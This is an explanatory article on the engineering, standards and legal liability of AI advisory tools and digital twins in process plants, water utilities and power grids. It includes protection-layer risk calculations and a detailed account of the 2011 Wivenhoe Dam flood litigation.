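Engineers choose the level with a layer-of-protection analysis. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, traces the standard book on the method, published in 2001, to a conference in 1997. The analysis multiplies the frequency of an upset, $f$, by the probability $p_i$ that each layer fails:

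$$\text{accidents per year} = f \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots$$

Suppose that the column's pressure control fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve fails to open one time in 100. These are typical values from the course. Without an automatic shutdown, the column would burst once in 10,000 years:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

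The course's limit for an accident that kills one person is once in 100,000 years. The shutdown therefore has to reduce the risk another tenfold, which requires SIL 1. The course's own calculation for the column includes no risk reduction from the operator, so the shutdown has to reduce the risk a hundredfold, which requires SIL 2.

### When bad advice causes the upset

Now suppose that the plant owner installs an advisory tool that recommends pressure settings, and that once in ten years an operator follows bad advice and the pressure rises too far. The hazard now has two causes. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) examines this situation for the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Engineers can find the total risk by adding up the accident rates from each cause.

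If the operator responded to the alarm as reliably as before, the new cause would double the number of accidents. But an operator who has just followed the advice may believe that the pressure will soon fall, especially if the tool still predicts that it will. In the worst case, the operator never responds in time:

| | Control fails | Bad advice, operator responds as usual | Bad advice, operator misled |
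|---|---|---|---|
| Upsets per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operator fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SIL 1 shutdown fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accidents per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

If the tool misleads the operator, the total rises to 0.00011 accidents per year. This is eleven times the rate without the tool, although the tool only doubles the number of upsets. To meet the limit again, the shutdown would have to fail less than 0.91% of the time, which requires SIL 2. If the tool also misled the operator whenever the pressure control failed, accidents would be twenty times as frequent as without the tool.

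Purdue University warns analysts not to count the operator as a safeguard more than once, and not to count equipment from a control loop whose failure caused the upset. By the same reasoning, if an operator caused the upset by following the tool, analysts should not count on that operator to stop it unless the operator has independent information and would act on it.

Operators may also follow dangerous advice more often than once in ten years, and the plant owner would need decades of trials to confirm a rate that low. If operators followed such advice once a year, the shutdown would need to meet SIL 3.

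### Why advice stays outside the protection system

Engineers usually keep a learned model out of the shutdown system because they cannot test the model in every situation and its developers may change it every few months. The column's shutdown rule fits in one sentence, and engineers can test it with simulated sensor readings.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes combining forecasts with a separate emergency shutdown on ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the software estimates the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary. The shutdown uses conventional logic and triggers when hydrogen reaches 4% of the air, the lowest concentration that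 can burn, whatever the forecast shows.

This separation prevents the software from blocking the shutdown, but the software's errors can still mislead operators. In tests, the forecast concentration was off by about 1.8 percentage points on average, nearly half the flammable limit. A forecast of 3% would therefore leave operators unsure whether the gas will become flammable. Errors near the limit may be smaller, because the average includes much higher concentrations. The software also displays the uncertainty of each forecast.

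The software also keeps its first estimate of the leak rate for the rest of the event. If a crack widens after ten seconds, the forecast will be too low, and an operator who trusts it may wait until the shutdown triggers. The test data came from real and simulated releases in a 5.8-metre channel, not from a ship.

An advisory tool can also make a plant rely on its protection more often. Suppose a column normally runs at 5.5 bar and shuts down at 6 bar. Its hourly pressure readings vary independently around the set value, with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. Random variation would trigger the shutdown about once in 400 years. If operators raise the set value to 5.7 bar because an optimiser calculates that it is more profitable, the shutdown will trigger about once a month.

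Each shutdown interrupts production. A SIL 1 shutdown may also fail one time in ten, so about once a year the relief valve would be the only automatic protection left. The actual figure could be lower, because frequent use reveals a fault in the shutdown system sooner. But frequent shutdowns also tempt staff to raise the limit or bypass the system. A plant owner can watch for this problem by counting shutdowns and near-shutdowns before and after installing the tool.

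Automatic shutdowns cannot prevent some kinds of harm. Suppose a town's water tank holds 2,400 cubic metres, and a twin recommends leaving the supply pumps off for ten hours, until electricity is cheaper. The twin forecasts demand of 200 cubic metres an hour, which would leave 400 in the tank. If customers use 260 an hour because the day is hot, the tank will be empty in just over nine hours. A low-level trip could protect the pumps that draw from the tank by stopping them before they run dry, but it would also cut off the customers. The utility needs a different safeguard, such as a control that starts the supply pumps whenever the tank falls to a minimum reserve, regardless of the twin's advice.

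A column that has been shut down is safe once it has cooled, but shutting down a grid or a waterworks harms its customers. On a grid, protective disconnections can also spread a failure, as they did in the Iberian blackout.

### Limits on learned advice

Designers can also restrict the advice. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, for example, the software showed the operator the learned agent's setting only if it lay within the range given by a model that engineers can read. The agent proposed 5.6 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, and the software showed this setting because the range was 4 to 7. If the agent had proposed 12, the software would have shown only the range.

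The readable model and the agent make up for each other's weaknesses. The readable model divides each quantity into intervals to keep the calculation manageable, so it can recommend only a range. The agent can pick an exact value, but engineers cannot easily find out why it chose it. They can, however, check the readable model's equations and notice, for example, that someone entered a temperature in degrees Celsius where the gas equation needs kelvin.

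The range depends on the diagnosis, so it can be wrong if the diagnosis is wrong. When the main nitrogen supply failed, the model first diagnosed a fault in the automatic control. It corrected this after ten seconds, when the flow had still not recovered. During those ten seconds, a learned setting could have passed the range check and still been wrong for the actual fault. A fixed range based on the equipment's limits would not depend on the diagnosis, but it would have to be wide enough for every situation, so it would let through more bad settings.

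A twin can also simulate an action before anyone carries it out. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes this use for data centres and their networks. Simulation can find problems that a range check misses. For example, two pumps may together empty a tank even though each runs within its permitted range, or a setting may be safe now but not in an hour. Unlike a fixed range check, however, simulation depends on the twin's starting data, parameters and forecast, any of which may be wrong.

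When checks share data or assumptions, one fault can defeat several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. In the formaldehyde plant, the normal tank pressure is 101.2 to 102.6 kilopascals, and the model treats anything below 96.8 as critical. Suppose the real pressure is 96.5 but the sensor reads 101.5. The agent recommends a setting for a tank at normal pressure, the range check accepts it, and the simulation predicts no problem, because all three use the same false reading.

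Even a partial overlap in what two checks miss weakens their combined protection. Suppose a range check and a simulation each miss 10% of dangerous recommendations. If half of each check's misses are the same recommendations, because both checks rely on the same faulty sensor, at least 5% of dangerous recommendations get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

A shutdown can fail along with the forecast if both use the same sensor readings, as they do in Flehmig and colleagues' hydrogen system. If the sensors read too low, the forecast will look reassuring and the shutdown will trigger too late. Separate sensors for the shutdown, preferably of a different type, would remove much of this risk. A relief valve on the column is even more independent because it responds directly to the pressure.

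Hazard analysts can also miss what the software misses. A layer-of-protection analysis covers only the hazards on its list, and some engineers now use language models to draft that list. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers reviewing such a draft spend most of their effort checking what it contains and too little looking for what is missing. In one test that Siddique cites, only 19 to 37% of the hazard scenarios from four language models were valid.

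Siddique proposes that engineers and the AI analyse the hazards separately and then combine the results. The argument is based on a mathematical model with estimated values, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the evidence that people adopt an AI's wrong answers when they see them first. The extra work of making separate lists is also small compared with the harm a missed hazard could cause.

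### What the functional-safety standards require

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protection equipment working correctly. The general international standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies to process plants. Companies that follow IEC 61511 analyse the hazards, decide how much risk each safety function must remove, design the function, and verify that it reaches its safety integrity level. After installation, they must maintain and test it and control any changes.

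The standards distinguish random hardware failures, such as a worn valve that sticks, from systematic failures. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design error, and recurs until someone changes the design or procedure. A duplicate valve helps against random failures, but two computers running the same faulty program will fail together. Engineers therefore try to prevent systematic failures by specifying exactly what the software should do and reviewing and testing it against that specification.

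Learned components fit this process badly, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot write down the correct behaviour in advance, so there is no complete specification to test against. If the training data leave out important cases, the model will be wrong in those cases. More data can make this worse if nearly all describe ordinary conditions, because the model then gives less weight to rare, critical ones. A model that keeps learning in service also comes to differ from the version engineers tested.

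The older software standards also accept some components as "proven in use". To show this, a company needs records of the conditions in which the component worked, a sufficiently low rate of dangerous failures, and an analysis of how the new use differs. Flehmig and colleagues consider it an open question whether this can work for AI. A model that is retrained every month might never build up a long enough record.

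ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, so it gives information and advice but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards fully to Class I and partly to Class II, while Class III needs other methods.

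The report also grades uses of AI, from level A1, where AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to level D, where it has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it. Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen software at level D. Level D means the software cannot interfere with the shutdown, but it does not limit how often the software's bad advice makes a shutdown necessary. The plant owner still has to include that frequency in the layer-of-protection analysis.

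For systems that need more control over the AI, the report describes three designs:

- a conventional backup that takes over when it detects a problem
- a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions
- several models whose outputs the system compares or combines

The range check in the formaldehyde plant resembles the second design. The third design helps only if the models make different errors, which is unlikely if they were all trained on the same flawed data.

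A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 will give guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, and Part 3 will give examples. BSI reports that AI and functional-safety experts are writing the series together and that it will address how security threats can affect safety.

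Until ISO/IEC publishes its series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a plant owner who wants to use a learned model in a safety function has to justify it under standards written for conventional software. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development.

### Protecting the twin and its data

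A digital twin needs live data, so it adds connections between the plant's equipment and other computers, sometimes including a vendor's. An intruder might use such a connection to reach the controls. False data can also do harm even if no intruder reaches the controls, because an operator may follow the resulting bad advice. Mark Robens of Siemens Energy raises a similar concern, saying that AI in power plants depends on trusted control and cybersecurity (Larson, 2026, *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*).

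A one-way data link carries readings out of the plant's control network but cannot carry anything back, so an intruder who takes over the twin cannot use the link to send commands to the equipment. One-way links suit advisory mode, but closed-loop mode needs a return path. A one-way link also does not stop false readings from reaching the twin.

Plausibility checks can catch some of those false readings. The hydrogen software has an input guard that checks the format, range and integrity of incoming data. Utilities can also compare physically related readings. If flow meters show that a tank is filling but its level gauge shows no change, at least one reading is wrong or water is escaping. Staff can investigate before they act on the twin's advice. The same check also finds broken sensors.

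A check of this kind will miss false readings that agree with each other. Staff therefore need at least a few gauges that they can read on site and that do not send their values through the same network. Comparing their readings with the twin's data once a week takes little effort, but a false reading could go unnoticed for several days.

Operators need a way to run the system without the twin if they no longer trust the data. This requires local gauges, hand controls, written procedures and a clear rule about who may switch the twin off. The shutdown system should keep working throughout, so it must not depend on the twin's network or software. A water utility can test these arrangements by running a quiet night shift without the twin. Staff might find that the only up-to-date list of valve positions is in the twin.

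## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

If a bad recommendation gets past every safeguard, a court may have to decide who pays for the damage. Suppose a vendor's program overstates how much power a line can carry, the grid company doesn't check the figure, and an operator approves a plan that damages the line. All three have some causal responsibility. Professional duty depends instead on what a competent person in the same job would have done. An operator who followed a sound procedure and could not have seen the error may have done nothing wrong.

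Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or a penalty, and it depends partly on statutes and contracts. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence (vicarious liability). A statute may protect a public body from liability even when its staff made a mistake. Claimants may pursue the model's builder, if it is not the vendor, and sometimes the regulator that approved the operating rules.

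### The Brisbane flood of January 2011

The New South Wales courts that heard the claims about Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, examined simulation-based decisions more closely than most courts have. The details are in the Supreme Court's judgment, *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), and the Court of Appeal's, *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021).

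The dam stores drinking water and holds back floods, and space used for one is unavailable for the other. The water level is normally no higher than 67 metres above sea level, and the space above that is for floods. Just above 75.7 metres, the first of three embankments is designed to wash away, releasing water uncontrollably. About half of the river's catchment lies below the dam. A release takes about 16 hours to reach Moggill, the last gauge before the city. The operating manual treated 4,000 cubic metres per second at Moggill as the flow above which homes and businesses would flood.

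Four engineers directed the releases in shifts. Terry Malone and John Tibaldi worked for Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam. Robert Ayre, the senior engineer, worked for the contractor SunWater, and John Ruffini worked for the State of Queensland.

The engineers' flood model used readings from more than 100 rain and river stations to calculate how much water would reach the dam. They based releases on runs that included only rain that had already fallen, which they called "rain on the ground". The trial judge found that these runs supported planning for no more than 12 to 15 hours ahead.

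Forecasts covered a much longer period. On the morning of 8 January, the one-day forecast was for 30–50 mm of rain upstream of the dam and the four-day forecast was for 100–300 mm. Releasing water before the rain arrives makes room in the lake, and the released water can pass the city before the rivers downstream reach their peak. But if the rain falls downstream of the dam instead, an early release makes the flood worse. The four-day forecasts were also coarse. Each grid square covered 2,500 square kilometres, so the whole area draining into the dam was only about three squares in size.

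Figures in the appeal judgment show how much the choice mattered on the night of 9 January. The lake stood at 69.44 metres and held about 1,450 million cubic metres. Rain that had already fallen would add about 600 million, enough to raise the lake to roughly 74 metres if the gates stayed shut. Four days of forecast rain would bring the total added to about 1,200 million and raise the lake to 77.5 metres, above the trigger level of all three embankments. To stay below 74 metres, the engineers would have had to release about 1,750 cubic metres per second for four days, starting immediately, but they were releasing about 1,400.

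The engineers had opened the gates on the afternoon of 7 January and then kept releases low enough to leave two rural bridges open. Extreme rain fell from 9 to 11 January. On the 11th, inflow exceeded 11,000 cubic metres per second, and the engineers had to make large releases to protect the dam. The flow at Moggill peaked the next day at about 10,700 cubic metres per second. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), the releases accounted for between 39% and 51% of the peak.

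### The 2019 finding of negligence

Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a flooded sports shop, sued Seqwater, SunWater and the State on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. The case depended on the manual, which required engineers to predict the lake's level using the "best forecast rainfall" and to choose a strategy accordingly. If they expected the level to exceed 68.5 metres, their priority had to change from keeping bridges open to protecting urban areas. Above 74 metres, the safety of the dam came first.

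The trial judge, Robert Beech-Jones, found that the engineers had in substance ignored the forecasts and put the bridges ahead of the city. They continued to protect the bridges even after the measured water level passed 68.5 metres on the morning of 8 January. He said he had been cautious about hindsight, but that the engineers had failed to follow a manual they had helped to write, and that these were not mistakes made in the heat of the moment.

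The claimants called Ronald Christensen, a civil engineer, to show what competent engineers would have done. He had simulated ten alternative ways of operating the dams. The defendants cross-examined him for 22 days, partly on whether he had used hindsight. The judge accepted three of the ten simulations. He held that a competent engineer had to use the four-day forecast but could reasonably distrust the eight-day one.

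A second expert put the simulated releases into a hydraulic model that calculated the flood depth for each 10-by-10-metre square. This was necessary because the claimants could recover only for damage that better operation would have prevented. In two of the accepted simulations, the flow at Moggill still peaked at about 8,300 cubic metres per second, so homes that flood at that flow would have been damaged anyway. The judge found that the Rodriguez shop would have stayed dry. He later divided liability between Seqwater (50%), SunWater (30%) and the State (20%).

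### The reversal for the dam's owner

SunWater and the State settled, and a judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, according to the claimants' law firm, Maurice Blackburn. Seqwater continued its appeal alone and won in September 2021.

The New South Wales Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take forecasts into account. But the trial judge had also read the manual as telling them to predict the lake's level as if they would release no water, and the appeal judges used an example to show the problem with this reading. If a lake at 68 metres receives 500 cubic metres per second for four days and releases water at the same rate, its level does not change. If the engineers ignored the releases, they would predict an extra 173 million cubic metres or so in the lake and switch to a strategy for protecting the city, although the city was in no danger.

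The trial judge's findings against Seqwater's engineers for 6 to 9 January depended on this assumption. Without it, the evidence did not establish that every competent engineer would have chosen a different strategy. The appeal judges also found that Malone had acted reasonably in ending an earlier flood operation on 2 January, when the lake was 10 centimetres above its normal maximum and the forecasts showed little immediate rain.

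They then applied a more lenient test, which the trial judge had considered irrelevant. Under section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable. The claimants had no evidence of what other dam operators would have thought. Four experienced engineers with three employers had also agreed on what to do, and Seqwater's two had followed the strategy set by Ayre, who worked for SunWater.

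The appeal judges did not approve of everything the engineers did. They accepted that Malone had conceded in his evidence that releases should have increased by 11 a.m. on 9 January, but found that waiting for a meeting that afternoon was not unreasonable enough to make Seqwater liable. They did not rule on whether SunWater or the State was liable. A private utility or software vendor can take limited comfort from the result, because section 36 protects only public authorities.

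### Hindsight, manuals and model runs

The appeal judges assessed the decisions by what the engineers knew or ought to have known at the time. On 7 January and for most of 9 January, it was not clear that any urban area would flood. The engineers were choosing between the certain closure of two bridges and a higher risk of flooding in the city. If closing the bridges cost $2 million and a flood cost $1 billion, for example, closing them would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a flood by more than 0.2 percentage points, whether or not a flood then occurred.

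By this standard, an engineer who had not looked at the four-day forecast would still have been responsible for ignoring it, because it was on a public website. The same reasoning would apply to an operator who never opened a digital twin's warning page.

The manual required the engineers to use forecasts, which ended the debate over whether forecasts were reliable enough to use at all. But it was unclear about whether a predicted water level should allow for planned releases, and two courts reached different answers. The appeal judges noted that engineers had written the manual for other engineers, and asked whether the engineers' reading of it was reasonable. They held that departing from the manual did not by itself prove negligence.

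A utility that writes rules for a digital twin can avoid this dispute by stating which forecast to use, how far ahead to look, and whether a predicted level assumes that operators carry out the current plan. Staff can then apply the draft rules to several past events and compare their answers. The Wivenhoe manual also had a procedure for departing from its rules, which nobody used during the flood. It required the senior engineer to try to reach Seqwater's chairperson and the head of a government department.

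Records mattered because memories had faded by the time of the trial, seven years later. The engineers accepted to some extent that they could not recall their reasoning beyond what their situation reports and saved model runs contained. The trial judge did not believe much of their testimony. The records helped both sides. The saved runs showed that the engineers had based releases on fallen rain, while their reports and emails showed that they had considered how forecast rain might affect the rivers downstream.

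### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include, under Annex III, AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In the wording adopted in 2024, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers property or people's health and safety. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, has since amended the Act, so companies need to check the current text.

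The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. For the uses in Annex III, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it generally comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly.

The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, so some simulation tools fall outside it. It probably does not cover a hydraulic model that solves equations written by engineers, but is much more likely to cover a trained surrogate model or reinforcement-learning agent. GridOptions is a less certain case because it relies on a filter and a shortest-path search.

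Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The utility must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover design and staffing, but not how many wrong recommendations operators catch.

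### An advisory tool under the definition

A water utility might use a learned tool that recommends which pumps to run, with an operator approving each plan before it takes effect. The utility could argue that the tool is not a safety component. The Act's introductory recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people and are not needed for the infrastructure to function, whereas this tool schedules pumps to save electricity. If it recommends a bad plan, the operator can reject it, and an independent low-level control also protects against the tank running empty.

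The opposing argument is that the definition also covers components whose failure creates danger, with no exception for human approval. The Act lists recommendations among the outputs of AI. Article 14 provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight alone can't make a system low-risk. An operator who can check a plan only against the tool's own predictions may approve one that leaves a hospital without water.

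The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A program that converts sensor readings into a standard format could qualify. A tool that discards thousands of plans and shows the operator five would have difficulty qualifying, because it strongly influences the operator's decision.

Which reading is better depends on what the tool is for and what happens when it fails. The cost-saving scheduler is probably not a safety component if the low-level control works independently of it. But it probably is one if the utility also relies on the software to warn of dangerously low pressure. The recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. No court has decided such a case, because the rules do not yet apply.

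### Rules and advice in the United States

American grid companies, nuclear plants and water utilities have to separate binding rules from a growing body of advice:

| Text | Binding? | Relevance to an advisory tool |
|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards approved by the federal energy regulator | Yes, for the grid companies they cover | The company must still assess the grid and employ certified operators |
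| NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operation (2024) | No | Discusses uses and risks |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations and licence conditions | Yes, for licence holders | Control of the reactor remains with licensed people |
| The commission's AI strategy, and a 2024 paper with its British and Canadian counterparts | No | Helps the regulator and companies prepare |
| Guidance from CISA and its partners on AI in operational technology (December 2025) | No | Recommends governance, testing, oversight and ways to fail safely |

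NERC's standards apply whether a person or a program prepares the advice. For example, transmission operators must ensure that the condition of the grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes. If an AI tool that normally does this stops working, the operator needs another way to do it. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

US nuclear regulations have long allowed only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, to handle a reactor's controls. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public if a licensed senior operator approves. A software recommendation does not replace that approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been revising many of its rules under a May 2025 executive order, so plant owners have to check the current wording.

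CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote its guidance with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises companies to consider whether they need AI, demand transparency from vendors and keep people responsible for safety, and it warns against letting large language models make safety decisions. Companies do not break the law merely by ignoring the guidance, but a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

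### Operator, vendor or utility

The best argument for holding the operator responsible is that they could have stopped the plan and may have had information the model lacked. If a crew has reported a damaged line and the operator still approves a plan that uses it, the model's error is a weak excuse. The argument fails if the operator's only means of checking the plan contained the same error. In practice, claimants usually sue the employer, as they did over Wivenhoe, because it is vicariously liable and has more money.

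A vendor may be the only party that knows where its model performed badly. Suppose tests showed large errors above 1.25 times normal demand, and the vendor did not tell its customers. The vendor could easily have warned them all, while each utility would have had to repeat the tests to find the problem. If the vendor gave a clear warning and the utility used the model at higher demand anyway, most of the blame moves to the utility. Under the AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk also takes on the provider's duties.

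A new EU directive on product liability strengthens some claims against vendors. It covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. The directive compensates only individuals, so a company like Rodriguez & Sons could not use it. Utilities mostly depend on their contracts, which may not help them. In the 2019 case, Seqwater tried to recover its losses from SunWater, but the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that their contract excluded such losses.

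The case against the utility is usually the strongest of the three, because the utility chose the tool, set the operators' workload and wrote the rules for approval. It can also demand test results from the vendor and reports from its staff. Its best defence is that it had to balance competing public needs and followed a procedure the regulator had approved. Queensland law transferred a dam owner's liability to the State if the owner followed its approved manual honestly and without negligence. But this gave Seqwater little extra protection, because if a court found no negligence, there would be no liability to transfer.

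Dividing work between employers can make responsibility harder to establish. The New South Wales Court of Appeal considered it artificial to assess breaches shift by shift, because the engineers had worked together on the flood operation. Yet Seqwater was answerable for its own two engineers but not for the senior engineer whose strategy they followed. A utility that uses outside staff or a vendor's remote experts should therefore settle in advance who has the final say and who pays for their mistakes.

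### Records that would let a court decide

In the framework that Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose, a regulatory officer checks whether the final decision complies with established standards. Nobody has time for that in the minutes after a fault, so the check has to happen later and depends on what the software and the operator recorded:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the error came from the vendor's program or a local change |
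| Inputs and their arrival times, including unused forecasts | What the operator knew or could have known |
| Options shown and the rules that removed others | Whether the operator could have chosen a safer plan |
| Warnings and uncertainty displayed | Whether the operator could see the model's limits |
| The choice, its time and the reason for it | Whether the operator used independent judgement |
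| Measurements afterwards | Whether the model's error contributed to the damage |

Operators can give their reason in one sentence, but they should write it when they make the decision. An investigator can learn much more from "Crew at the other substation until 22:00" than from "recommended by the system". Operators should also record why they reject plans, or the company will have evidence only of the advice they followed.

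The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and utilities must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Many lawsuits start later than that. Rodriguez & Sons, for example, sued in 2014, three years after the flood. A utility should keep records for as long as people can bring claims, and preserve old model versions so an expert can rerun them.

With such records, an investigator could work out who was responsible for the damaged line in the example. If the vendor supplied a limit of 100 megawatts although its own tests had shown 90, the evidence points to the vendor. If the vendor sent a correction a month before the accident and the grid company never installed it, the grid company is the more likely defendant. If the screen showed the correct limit and a red warning, and the operator approved the plan after four seconds without giving a reason,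 the investigator would next ask how many other plans the company expected that operator to review that evening.
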